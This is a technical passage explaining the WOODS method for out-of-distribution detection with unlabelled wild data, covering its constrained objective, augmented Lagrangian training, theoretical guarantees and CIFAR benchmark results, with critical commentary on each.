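Among detectors with the same false alarm rate, the one that accepts the fewest wild inputs also misses the fewest OOD inputs. WOODS ("Wild OOD detection sans-Supervision"), a training method for neural networks by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, is based on this fact from the previous section. It continues training a classifier that is already in use, with labelled and wild inputs together.

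### The objective and its two limits

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the labelled ID inputs with labels $y_j$, and let $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_m$ be the wild inputs. The detector $g_\theta$ and the classifier $f_\theta$ share the weights $\theta$ of one network. WOODS aims to minimise the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts,

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{g_\theta(\tilde x_i) = \text{in}\}$$

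subject to a limit $\alpha$ on the false alarm rate and a limit $\tau$ on the classification error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{g_\theta(x_j) = \text{out}\} \le \alpha, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(x_j) \ne y_j\} \le \tau$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The limit $\alpha$ rules out the trivial solution of flagging everything. The limit $\tau$ does not appear in the work of Blanchard and colleagues, who trained a detector without a classifier.

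Gradient descent cannot work with these counts, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no decision, which makes the gradient zero. Katz-Samuels and colleagues therefore use the energy $E(x)$ as the detection score, accept inputs with energy below zero, and replace each count with a smooth sigmoid function of the energy. With a positive slope $w$, the losses are

$$\text{wild loss} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,wE(\tilde x)}}, \qquad \text{ID loss} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wE(x)}}$$

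The wild loss is close to 1 for a wild input that the detector clearly accepts and close to 0 for one that it clearly flags. The ID loss is the reverse. With $w = 1$, it is 0.05 for a labelled input with an energy of −3 and 0.95 for one with an energy of 3. A larger $w$ makes the curve steeper, so the loss is closer to a 0-or-1 count. Training adjusts $w$ together with the network's other weights. For classification, the usual cross-entropy loss replaces the error count, so $\tau$ becomes a limit on that loss.

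The paper's printed formulas have the opposite signs in the exponents and make sense only if $w$ is negative. With a positive $w$, they would train the network to give familiar inputs high energy. In their conference slides, Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe the score as "higher for ID samples", so the printed signs probably come from confusing the energy with its negative.

For any energy, the wild loss and the ID loss add up to 1, just as the acceptance and flagging rates do. The identity linking the wild acceptance rate to the false alarm and miss rates therefore also holds for the smooth losses.

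The sigmoid has another property that suits wild data. Energy-regularised training, described earlier, also raises the energy of everything in the outlier set, but its squared penalty pushes hardest on the inputs with the lowest energy, which are the most familiar-looking ones. Take the two images from the first section, with energies of −11.19 and −7.11, and suppose that both turn up in the wild data. The push on each is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the energy:

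| Wild image | Energy | Push, energy-regularised ($m_{\text{out}} = -5$) | Push, WOODS ($w = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph (ID) | −11.19 | 12.4 | 0.000014 |
| House number (OOD) | −7.11 | 4.2 | 0.00082 |

Energy-regularised training pushes the familiar photograph three times as hard as the house number, while WOODS pushes the house number 59 times as hard as the photograph. But both WOODS pushes are tiny at first, and an OOD input with very low energy is barely pushed. A smaller slope makes the WOODS pushes larger but more even. At $w = 0.1$, they are 0.019 and 0.022.

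### A variant with its own output

WOODS-alt, a variant by the same team, does not use the energy. It adds a small network with one hidden layer of 300 units, which takes the classifier's last internal features as its input and outputs a single number $h(x)$, positive for OOD. The losses are

$$\text{wild loss} = \max(0,\, 1-h(\tilde x)), \qquad \text{ID loss} = \max(0,\, 1+h(x))$$

and the rest of the method stays the same.

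A separate output gives the detector more freedom, but before training it does no better than guessing, whereas the energy of an ordinary classifier is already a reasonable score. Katz-Samuels and colleagues therefore expect WOODS-alt to do worse than WOODS when later OOD inputs differ from those in the wild data, and they mention seeing this in some experiments.

### The augmented Lagrangian method

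Gradient descent minimises a single number, so the two limits have to become part of that number. The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, does this by adding one term per constraint. Let $u$ be the amount by which a loss exceeds its limit:

$$u_1 = \text{average ID loss} - \alpha, \qquad u_2 = \text{average classification loss} - \tau$$

Each constraint has a multiplier $\lambda$ and a penalty weight $\beta > 0$, and its term is

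$$\psi_\beta(u, \lambda) = \begin{cases} \lambda u + \dfrac{\beta}{2}u^2 & \text{if } \lambda + \beta u \ge 0 \\[2mm] -\dfrac{\lambda^2}{2\beta} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The network minimises the average wild loss plus $\psi_{\beta_1}(u_1, \lambda_1) + \psi_{\beta_2}(u_2, \lambda_2)$.

In the gradient, the wild loss always has a weight of 1, and the constrained loss is weighted by the slope of $\psi$ with respect to $u$, which equals $\max(0, \lambda + \beta u)$. The strength of the constraint's effect on a training step depends on this slope, here called the pull.

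Training then repeats three steps:

1. For one epoch (a fixed number of training steps), draw batches of 128 labelled and 128 wild images, compute the total loss on each pair of batches, and take a gradient step on the network's weights.
2. At the end of the epoch, compute $u_1$ and $u_2$ on all the labelled data and update each multiplier by a gradient step in the upward direction, $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \mu_2 \max(u, -\lambda/\beta)$, where $\mu_2$ is a learning rate.
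3. If a loss exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance, multiply the corresponding $\beta$ by a factor $\gamma > 1$.

In the second step, the printed algorithm takes the gradient with respect to $\theta$. This must be a misprint for $\lambda$, because a gradient with one entry per network weight cannot be added to two multipliers.

Consider the constraint on false alarms with $\beta = 1$, $\mu_2 = 1$ and a multiplier that starts at zero. Suppose the ID loss exceeds its limit by 0.04 for two epochs and then falls to 0.04 below it. For simplicity, $u$ stays constant within each epoch.

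| Epoch | $\lambda$ during the epoch | $u$ | Pull | Pull without the quadratic term | $\lambda$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

In the first epoch, $\psi$ is $\frac12 \times 0.04^2 = 0.0008$. In the second it is $0.04 \times 0.04 + 0.0008 = 0.0024$, and the pull has doubled although the violation is the same. The pull thus keeps growing while a violation persists. Once the constraint has some slack, the multiplier shrinks and the pull drops to zero by the fourth epoch. The false alarm limit then has no effect on training, and the network trains on the wild loss until the ID loss gets close to the limit again.

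The fifth column shows the plain Lagrangian method, which uses the multiplier alone. Its response is an epoch late: it has no pull when the violation first appears, and its pull is strongest in the third epoch, when the constraint already has slack. Delays like this can make training swing back and forth across the limit. The penalty method uses the quadratic term alone. Its pull is $\beta u$, so it pulls only while the limit is exceeded. If holding the network in place takes a pull of 0.9, then keeping the violation down to 0.01 requires $\beta = 90$. Penalty weights of this size make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, so gradient descent has to take tiny steps. With both terms, $\lambda$ can supply the pull of 0.9 while $u$ is zero.

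*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) summarises what is known about convergence. On non-convex problems, which include nearly all neural network training, the plain Lagrangian method can fail to reach some solutions. Under regularity conditions, if $\beta$ is large enough, gradient steps that start near any strict local solution converge to it. Raising $\beta$ further reduces oscillation but eventually brings back the difficulty with steep directions.

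Deep learning researchers more often keep the plain Lagrangian and damp its multiplier by adding a correction for how much the constraint violation has just changed. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that this is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method if the multiplier is updated after every gradient step. They recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian for methods that take many steps between multiplier updates. WOODS is one of these methods, since it updates its multiplier only once per epoch.

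Oscillating multipliers are a recurring problem in safe reinforcement learning, where a system learns to earn rewards while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the oscillation to the interaction between the multiplier and the learned behaviour, and proposes making the multiplier respond more smoothly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a control loop and adjusts the multiplier with a controller that estimates disturbances.

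### Settings, and a run that failed

Katz-Samuels and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and the tolerance to 0.05, and $\tau$ to twice the loss of the pre-trained classifier. They tried factors $\gamma$ of 1.1 and 1.5 and multiplier learning rates $\mu_2$ of 0.1, 1 and 2. They report that the average ID loss fell to within the tolerance of its limit.

The tolerance affects only the growth of $\beta$. In the worked example, the violation of 0.04 raised the multiplier but would have left $\beta$ at 1. A violation of 0.06 would raise both. The tolerance allows an average ID loss of up to 0.10, twice the nominal limit.

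The classifier's loss starts at half the limit $\tau$. If $\lambda_2$ starts at zero, the classification constraint therefore has no effect at first, and because the objective contains no classification loss, nothing in the first steps preserves the classifier's accuracy. How much accuracy could be lost within the limit depends on the pre-trained loss. If that loss were 0.02, the average could rise to 0.04. A misclassified image has a loss of at least $\log 2 = 0.69$, because the correct class then has a probability of at most one half, so at most $0.04/0.69 = 5.8\%$ of the training images could be misclassified.

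Training on batches adds a small bias. Suppose two batches have ID losses of 0.01 and 0.09, so their average is 0.05 and the constraint holds. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the first batch contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.0008, because $\psi$ penalises a loss above 0.05 but doesn't reward one below it. Katz-Samuels and colleagues point out that the average batch loss is never below the true augmented Lagrangian, so training on batches only approximates the method. For batches of 128, the noise is modest. If each ID loss were either 0 or 1, the batch average would typically vary by about 0.02.

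The rule for $\beta$ is a bigger practical concern, because it can raise the penalty weight every epoch and never lowers it. Some schedules for the augmented Lagrangian method raise the weight only when the violation has not shrunk enough since the last update. The WOODS rule raises it even if the violation is steadily shrinking, so a $\beta$ that starts at 1 passes 20 after eight violating epochs with $\gamma = 1.5$, or after 32 with $\gamma = 1.1$.

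Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, encountered this problem when applying WOODS to a classifier of apple leaf diseases with about 8,500 labelled training images. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\mu_2 = 0.1$, $\beta_1$ grew past 20, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energies of familiar images rose from −8 towards 0. Shah stabilised training by lowering $\mu_2$ to 0.001, loosening $\alpha$ to 0.1 and capping $\beta$ at 5. The resulting classifier had a balanced accuracy of 91.6%, compared with 93.4% before WOODS training.

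According to Shah, the multiplier overshot after every violation, which made $\beta$ grow further and let the wild loss dominate. This fits the formulas poorly, since $\beta_1$ multiplies the ID constraint, which should push familiar energies down. An implementation that followed the printed signs with a positive $w$ would produce the symptoms Shah describes. An image with an energy of −8 would have an ID loss of nearly 1, the constraint would fail in every epoch, and the growing penalty would drive familiar energies up. Shah's paper gives the detection loss only in general form, so this alternative explanation remains a guess.

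Developers also need a way to choose settings such as $\gamma$ and $\mu_2$. In their experiments, Katz-Samuels and colleagues used a validation set that included images known to be OOD, which an operator with only wild data would not have. In an appendix, they propose instead applying the training objective to held-out data, by selecting the trained network and threshold that accept the fewest wild inputs while flagging at most a share $\alpha$ of ID inputs.

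This selection step has a much better guarantee than the training because it compares only a handful of finished networks. The factor $1/\pi$ from the previous section still applies. With 10,000 held-out wild inputs, a tenth of them OOD, an acceptance rate near 87% has a standard error of 0.34 percentage points, which corresponds to 3.4 points in the miss rate.

### The guarantee and its premises

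For the training step, the guarantee is Proposition 3.1 of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, the smooth-loss bound mentioned in the previous section. Write $s(x) = wE(x)$ for the detector's score and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the sigmoid. Let "opt" be the lowest average loss on OOD inputs that any weights could achieve within both limits, if the distributions were known exactly. Suppose that the weights solve the smooth training problem, with slightly relaxed limits. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

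$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{out}}}\big[\sigma(-s(x))\big] \le \text{opt} + \frac{c_1}{\pi}(\varepsilon_n + \varepsilon_m)$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[\sigma(s(x))\big] \le \alpha + c_2\,\varepsilon_n, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[\text{classification loss}\big] \le \tau + c_3\,\varepsilon_n$$

where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. In words, with enough data the trained detector is nearly as good as the best one available, and it nearly respects both limits on new ID inputs. The error term for a sample of size $k$ is

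$$\varepsilon_k = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(6/\delta)}{k}} + 2\mathcal{R}_k$$

$\mathcal{R}_k$ is the Rademacher complexity of the model class, which measures how well its functions can fit $k$ random labels of $+1$ and $-1$.

Even without the complexity term, the bound on missed outliers is weak at realistic sample sizes. The CIFAR experiments split the 50,000 training images into 25,000 labelled images and 25,000 for building the wild data. With 25,000 inputs in each sample and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.020. The OOD loss is at most 1, but if $c_1 = 1$, the bound allows it to exceed the optimum by 0.39 at $\pi = 0.1$ and by 0.78 at $\pi = 0.05$.

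The complexity term weakens the bound much further for a large network. If the network can memorise random labels with outputs of $+1$ and $-1$, then $\mathcal{R}_k$ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Memorisation would also defeat the training objective. The network could learn to flag each wild image individually and accept each labelled one, which would bring the wild loss and the ID loss close to zero without teaching it anything about new inputs. Katz-Samuels and colleagues hope that the penalty on large weights, the need to classify well at the same time, and a small learning rate from a pre-trained starting point will prevent this. These precautions are reasonable, but the theorem does not account for them.

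The proposition also assumes that some set of weights achieves the lowest OOD loss possible under the false alarm limit alone, has an average ID loss of exactly $\alpha$, and meets the classification limit. An average ID loss of exactly $\alpha$ is easy to reach with the energy score, because adding the same constant to all logits shifts every energy without changing the predicted classes. Meeting the classification limit at the same OOD loss requires that keeping the classifier accurate does not make detection worse, which may not hold when both tasks share most of a network.

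The theorem covers only two classes, while the experiments use 10 and 100. The proof for the detector does not depend on the number of classes, so the restriction looks like a simplification. The classification bound has a more awkward gap. Its proof assumes that the loss is bounded and changes gradually with the network's output, but the logarithmic loss in the theorem grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero. Keeping the probabilities away from zero would repair the argument.

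The last premise is that training finds the best solution to the smooth problem. For neural networks, even the results that Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien describe guarantee only convergence to a nearby local solution, and they assume exact gradients rather than noisy batches. The proposition is therefore best read as an argument for the objective, since it guarantees nothing about a trained network.

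### What the false alarm limit controls

Flagging more ID inputs, up to the allowed false alarm rate, improves the objective even when it doesn't help the detector catch more OOD inputs. Suppose that $\pi = 0.1$ and that ID and OOD inputs are perfectly separable. A detector with no errors accepts 90% of the wild inputs. One that catches every OOD input but also flags 5% of ID inputs accepts only $0.9 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%$, so it scores better on the objective.

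A detector that flags 5% of ID inputs and misses 44% of OOD inputs accepts $0.1 \times 0.44 + 0.855 = 89.9\%$ of the wild inputs. This gives it a lower wild loss than a perfect detector, which accepts 90%. A flexible network can normally find a better solution, but one that gets stuck partway through training could lower the wild loss by flagging ID images without learning much about OOD images.

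Nor does $\alpha$ directly limit the false alarm rate, since it applies to the average sigmoid loss. The two can differ in either direction:

| Scores $wE(x)$ of the ID inputs | Average ID loss | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to −2 | 0.119 | 0% |
| 95% far below zero, 5% far above | 0.05 | 5% |
| 90% far below zero, 10% barely above | 0.05 | 10% |

The detector in the top row raises no false alarms but violates the limit of 0.05, while the one in the bottom row meets the limit with a false alarm rate of 10%. Every false alarm has a loss of at least one half, so the false alarm rate is at most twice the average loss. An average loss of 0.10, the edge of the tolerance, therefore allows false alarms on up to 20% of the labelled data.

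WOODS-alt is stricter because its loss is at least 1 for every ID input that it flags. An average loss of at most $\alpha$ therefore keeps the false alarm rate on the training data at or below $\alpha$. However, Proposition 3.1 does not apply to WOODS-alt, because its two losses do not add up to a constant when $h(x)$ is outside the range from −1 to 1.

The reported evaluations don't use the threshold of zero, because FPR95 is computed at its own threshold. An operator can also set a different threshold, using held-out familiar data. The value of $\alpha$ therefore affects the ranking the network learns, while the false alarm rate in use depends on the threshold chosen.

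### Constraints or fixed penalties

A simpler method would drop the multipliers and minimise the average wild loss plus a fixed coefficient $c$ times the average ID loss. In terms of the miss rate $R_1$ and the false alarm rate $R_0$ (or their smooth versions), the identity from the previous section gives

$$R_{\text{wild}} + c\,R_0 = \pi R_1 + (c - 1 + \pi)\,R_0 + (1-\pi)$$

One percentage point of false alarms thus costs $(c-1+\pi)/\pi$ times as much as one point of misses:

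| Coefficient $c$ | $\pi = 0.05$ | $\pi = 0.1$ | $\pi = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −3 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 6 | 2 |

Where the figure is negative, the total falls with every additional false alarm, so the best detector flags everything. At $c = 1$, the method minimises the sum of the two error rates whatever the value of $\pi$, which is a sensible default for someone who cares about both equally. With any other coefficient, the balance between the two error rates depends on $\pi$, which the developers don't know. A limit on the ID loss means the same thing at every $\pi$, and training adjusts the multiplier to enforce it. This is probably the best reason to use constraints in this setting.

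Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue in general against using fixed penalties for requirements that are not negotiable. On non-convex problems, there may be no penalty coefficient that gives the right answer. In their example, the task is to minimise $\cos x$ for an angle $x$ between 0° and 90° while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°. Minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives 90° for every $c$ below 1, which violates the limit, and 0° for every $c$ above 1, which meets the limit but makes $\cos x$ as large as possible. The plain Lagrangian method doesn't converge on this problem, but the augmented Lagrangian method can.

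Ramirez and colleagues also argue that tuning coefficients takes a lot of computation, since each attempt requires a full training run. In one test, they trained a classifier under the requirement that the average predicted probability of one class be at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients across six orders of magnitude, and none gave an average at the 70% target. Fourteen gave averages of 54% or less, and the other six gave 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as learning rates for the multiplier, the Lagrangian method hit the target 15 times. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the coefficient that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient. The Lagrangian method added about 5% to the computation per run in this test and under 2% in another.

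The remaining argument for constraints is accountability. Anyone can check whether a model meets a stated limit, and relaxing the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues also list objections to their own position. A penalty fits better when the quantity is a preference with no natural threshold. Penalties are also simpler to implement, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, noisy batches make the multipliers fluctuate, and the remedies add more settings. A constraint that holds on the training data may also fail on new data, although they reply that penalties have the same problem.

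WOODS gets only some of these benefits. Its false alarm limit is hardly a firm requirement, because it applies to a sigmoid loss and the operator sets the threshold afterwards. The limit on classification loss is closer to a firm requirement, although allowing the training loss to double is arbitrary. WOODS does not obviously reduce tuning either. Katz-Samuels and colleagues list six combinations of $\gamma$ and $\mu_2$ for WOODS, but only three penalty coefficients each for Outlier Exposure and energy-regularised training, the two baselines trained on the same wild data. Shah had to change three settings before training was stable.

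It is also hard to tell how much the constraints contribute. The two baselines trained on wild data differ from WOODS in both their fixed penalties and their losses, so either difference could explain an advantage for WOODS. Training with WOODS's sigmoid losses and a fixed coefficient of 1 would separate the two effects.

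## Results when later outliers match the mixture, and when they do not

Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested WOODS in two settings. In the stationary setting, the OOD images in the wild data come from the same dataset as those in the test, for example house numbers in both. In the non-stationary setting, the wild data contain assorted photographs from the web, and the test uses datasets that the network was not trained on. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and 10% of the wild data OOD, WOODS's average FPR95 was 11.53% in the stationary setting and about 54% in the non-stationary one.

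### How the experiments imitate wild data

The wild data in these experiments are simulated. Katz-Samuels and colleagues took the in-distribution images from the unlabelled half of the CIFAR training set (25,000 of 50,000 images). Each of the 128 wild images in a training batch is OOD with probability $\pi$.

In the stationary setting, Katz-Samuels and colleagues reserved 30% of each OOD dataset for the test and divided the rest between the mixture and a validation set. In the non-stationary setting, the outliers came from 300K Random Images, the cleaned web collection described earlier. They started with a Wide ResNet-40-2 already trained on CIFAR, an image classifier with 40 layers that are twice as wide as in the standard design, and trained it for another 50 epochs. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

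This simulation is easier for the detector than a real deployment would be. Each step draws fresh outliers, so a low $\pi$ makes them rare in each batch but does not limit how many different ones the network trains on. If an epoch is one pass through the labelled images, 50 epochs at $\pi = 0.1$ include about 125,000 draws from a pool of about 208,000 web photographs. A fixed collection of wild data with 25,000 familiar images and the same $\pi$ would contain only about 2,800 outliers.

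The starting classifier may also have already been trained on the in-distribution images in the mixture. WOODS reached up to 75.98% accuracy on CIFAR-100 while training on half of the labels, compared with 75.96% for an ordinary classifier trained on all of them. This suggests that the starting classifier had learned the labels of all 50,000 images, including those later used as unlabelled wild data. If so, it would have given those images lower energies than new photographs of the same classes, making them easier to tell from outliers.

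### When the sources match

In the stationary setting, every method that used the mixture did far better than the ID-only methods in the same comparison. The best of those was the Mahalanobis detector. FPR95 and accuracy in percent, with CIFAR-100 as ID and $\pi = 0.1$:

| Method | SVHN | Textures | Places365 | Mean of five OOD sets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, ID data only | 57.5 | 39.4 | 88.8 | 59.63 | 76 |
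| Energy-regularised training on the mixture | 1.5 | 37.3 | 54.7 | 19.72 | 73 |
| Outlier Exposure on the mixture | 1.6 | 27.9 | 60.2 | 18.89 | 72 |
| WOODS | 0.5 | 17.9 | 37.9 | 11.53 | 75 |
| WOODS-alt | 0.1 | 9.1 | 29.6 | 7.80 | 75 |

The two sets missing from the table, LSUN-Crop and LSUN-Resize, are as easy as SVHN, with miss rates below 4% for all four methods that used the mixture. Katz-Samuels and colleagues warned in an earlier version of their paper that such easy sets make the average misleading. On Textures and Places365 alone, the mean miss rate is about 28% for WOODS and 44% for Outlier Exposure.

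Outlier Exposure lowered the miss rate by 41 points compared with the ID-only Mahalanobis detector. It did so even though it supposedly needs a clean outlier set and nine tenths of the outliers it trained on were ordinary CIFAR photographs. WOODS lowered the miss rate by 48 points. Most of the improvement over ID-only detection therefore comes from training on the source that supplies the test outliers, and a smaller part comes from how WOODS uses the mixture.

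WOODS-alt's lead over WOODS depends on the measure. In the earlier version of the paper, which averaged results over six OOD sets, WOODS-alt had a lower FPR95 (6.45% against 9.50%), but both methods had an AUROC of 97.84%. This may be because WOODS-alt trains under a 5% limit on false alarms, and FPR95 measures misses at that false alarm rate. The WOODS-alt loss also controls false alarms more strictly than the sigmoid loss of WOODS.

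With CIFAR-10 as ID, the stationary averages were 3.77% for WOODS, 7.38% for Outlier Exposure and 8.52% for energy-regularised training. Accuracy was close to 95% for WOODS and energy-regularised training, and about 94% for Outlier Exposure.

Having the same source of outliers in the mixture and the test helps less when those outliers resemble the known classes. With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers in both, a WOODS detector for CIFAR-10 missed 38.92% of the test outliers at $\pi = 0.1$. When the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 were ID and the other 50 were OOD, WOODS missed 41.28% of the OOD images.

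### When later outliers come from elsewhere

Replacing the test dataset in the mixture with 300K Random Images raised the FPR95 of WOODS on SVHN from 0.52% to 71.67%, and on Textures from 17.92% to 61.38%. The earlier version of the paper, with three runs per experiment, gives slightly different figures but allows a comparison of all five OOD sets. Again, CIFAR-100 is ID and $\pi = 0.1$:

| OOD test set | WOODS, same dataset in the mixture | WOODS, web photographs in the mixture | Energy score, ID data only | Mahalanobis, ID data only |
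|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.52 | 71.74 | 85.82 | 57.52 |
| LSUN-Crop | 0.93 | 13.72 | 35.32 | 91.18 |
| LSUN-Resize | 0.38 | 53.10 | 79.47 | 21.23 |
| Textures | 17.27 | 62.02 | 79.41 | 39.39 |
| Places365 | 37.33 | 63.86 | 80.56 | 88.83 |
| Mean | 11.29 | 52.89 | 72.12 | 59.63 |

On all five sets of outliers from new sources, WOODS still had a miss rate 14 to 26 points lower than the energy score of an ordinary classifier. But the Mahalanobis detector, which used no outliers, did better than WOODS on three of the five. ASH, a later ID-only method that discards most of a network's internal activations before computing a score, has an average miss rate of 42.81% on these sets. An operator who expects new kinds of outliers might therefore do better with a good score and no wild data.

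The 0.52% miss rate on SVHN shows how readily a network learns to recognise house numbers when they make up a tenth of its wild data. The images within most OOD test sets resemble one another, as house numbers do, so a detector can learn a single style and find it again in the test. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tested on held-out images from 300K Random Images, where the mixture and the later outliers match too. Yet with CIFAR-100 as ID and $\pi = 0.05$, WOODS missed 62.48% of them. Even with a clean set of outliers from the same collection, it missed 45.61%. The very low stationary miss rates thus depend on the outliers being similar to one another as well as coming from the same source as those in the mixture. Users of a real system would probably send it more varied outliers than house numbers.

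Changing the source of the outliers harms detection much less for CIFAR-10 classifiers than for CIFAR-100 ones. With web photographs in the mixture, WOODS missed an average of 9.67% of outliers over the same five test sets, compared with 3.74% when the sources matched. The best ID-only method in that comparison, CSI, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, missed 17.36%. The web photographs were therefore useful outliers for CIFAR-10, but for CIFAR-100 using them was hardly better than using the best ID-only detector.

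### What contamination costs

Katz-Samuels and colleagues varied $\pi$ from 0.05 to 1.0 with web photographs as the outliers. At $\pi = 1$ the set is clean, and all three methods train on outliers alone, as their inventors intended for two of them. The following means over the same five test sets come from the earlier version of the paper, with CIFAR-100 as ID. FPR95 in percent:

| $\pi$ | Outlier Exposure | Energy-regularised training | WOODS |
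|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 57.6 |
| 0.1 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 52.9 |
| 0.2 | 63.2 | 56.3 | 49.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 47.5 |
| 1.0 | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.9 |

WOODS leads Outlier Exposure by 21 points at $\pi = 0.1$, but the lead disappears when the outliers are clean. The pattern is the same for held-out web photographs in the final version of the paper. WOODS missed 62.48% and Outlier Exposure missed 75.33% at $\pi = 0.05$, compared with 45.61% and 44.29% at $\pi = 1$. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the three methods were also level at $\pi = 1$, with miss rates between 9.8% and 10.4% and standard errors of up to 0.4 points.

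This supports the criticism that outlier training assumes separable data, if "separable" means that the outlier set contains no familiar images. Such images harm Outlier Exposure, and they harm WOODS less. Outlier Exposure classified 74.9% of CIFAR-100 images correctly with a clean outlier set and between 72.6% and 73.2% with contaminated sets, as one would expect from a loss that pulls familiar images towards uniform predictions. The accuracy of WOODS stayed between 75.3% and 76.0%.

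But when the assumption fails, the older methods' miss rates rise only gradually as $\pi$ falls, as the earlier calculation for a contaminated set predicted. The miss rate of WOODS also rises gradually. Katz-Samuels and colleagues hold that energy-regularised training needs a clean set as much as Outlier Exposure does, yet it trails WOODS by only 6 to 9 points at $\pi = 0.2$ and below. A larger gap would not have been surprising, because its penalty pushes hardest on the wild images that look most familiar.

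Lowering $\pi$ both reduces the number of outliers the network learns from at each step and adds familiar images with the wrong target. A batch of 128 wild images contains about six outliers at $\pi = 0.05$ and 128 at $\pi = 1$. Training Outlier Exposure on six clean outliers per batch would show how much of the damage comes from contamination rather than from having fewer outliers.

The source of the outliers also matters more than their cleanness. In the earlier version's results, Outlier Exposure missed 43.8% of OOD images after training on clean web photographs, but only 18.7% after training on mixtures that contained the test dataset, even though nine tenths of each mixture was familiar images. The strongest argument for wild data is therefore that they come from where the system will be used. Being able to train on a contaminated set is useful mainly because it lets developers use such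 data.

### Choosing a model without known outliers

Katz-Samuels and colleagues tuned their methods on validation images they knew to be OOD, which an operator with only wild data would not have. For Textures, which has 5,640 images, their split leaves about 1,180 known outliers for validation, from the same source as the test images. An operator who had such a set could train on it. The reported miss rates are therefore somewhat optimistic for the methods' intended use.

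Their alternative, which needs no known outliers, selects the network that accepts the fewest held-out wild inputs at a fixed false alarm rate. Sampling error can be large compared with the differences at stake. Take two detectors with the stationary miss rates of WOODS and Outlier Exposure, 11.53% and 18.89%, a false alarm rate of 5% and $\pi = 0.1$. They accept

$$0.1 \times 0.1153 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 86.65\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 0.1889 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 87.39\%$$

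of the wild inputs. With 2,000 held-out wild inputs, each acceptance rate has a standard error of about 0.75 points, as large as the difference between them. Testing both detectors on the same inputs removes part of this noise, but an operator would still want many more.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues derive a guarantee for this procedure from the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues. With $n$ held-out ID inputs and $m$ held-out wild inputs, the miss rate $R_1$ of the chosen detector satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

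$$R_1 \le R_1^* + \frac{c}{\pi}(\varepsilon_n + \varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_k = \sqrt{\frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{k}}$$

where $R_1^*$ is the lowest miss rate that any candidate can reach within the false alarm limit, and $c$ is a constant. $V$ is the VC dimension of the candidates, the largest number of inputs that they can divide into "in" and "out" in every possible way. The guarantee requires scores that are spread out enough for a threshold to reach any false alarm rate exactly.

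$V$ is small here because the procedure compares six networks that are already trained. Moving one network's threshold can divide $k$ inputs in at most $k+1$ ways, so the six networks together can divide them in at most $6(k+1)$ ways. For $k = 6$, that is at most 42 of the $2^6 = 64$ possible divisions, so $V$ is at most 5.

Even so, the bound is loose. With 10,000 inputs of each kind, $\delta = 0.05$, $\pi = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, it allows the chosen detector's miss rate to be up to 57 percentage points higher than the best candidate's. A million inputs of each kind would reduce this to about 6 points. The standard error gives a more realistic estimate of accuracy.

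More data would not help if the outliers change after the selection, because the rule favours the network that best detects the outliers already in the wild data. In the stationary results, that network is WOODS-alt, but Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect WOODS to do better on outliers from a new source. A validation set of known outliers from the old source would have the same weakness.

### Tests by other researchers

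Narasimhan and colleagues, whose estimator also learns from a mixture, saw a similar loss when the test outliers came from a different source than the training outliers. Later papers on wild data have largely used the same CIFAR benchmark. *Medix* (2025) compares its method with WOODS, Outlier Exposure and energy-regularised training, and mixes Places365 into the wild data when Places365 is the test set. Its default $\pi$ is 0.5, where the older methods perform fairly similarly. *LoD* (2025) includes the same three baselines and mixes half of the CIFAR-100 training images with datasets such as SVHN, at $\pi$ of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A detector can do well on this kind of benchmark by learning the source of the test outliers, so a high rank is little evidence of how it would handle a new source.

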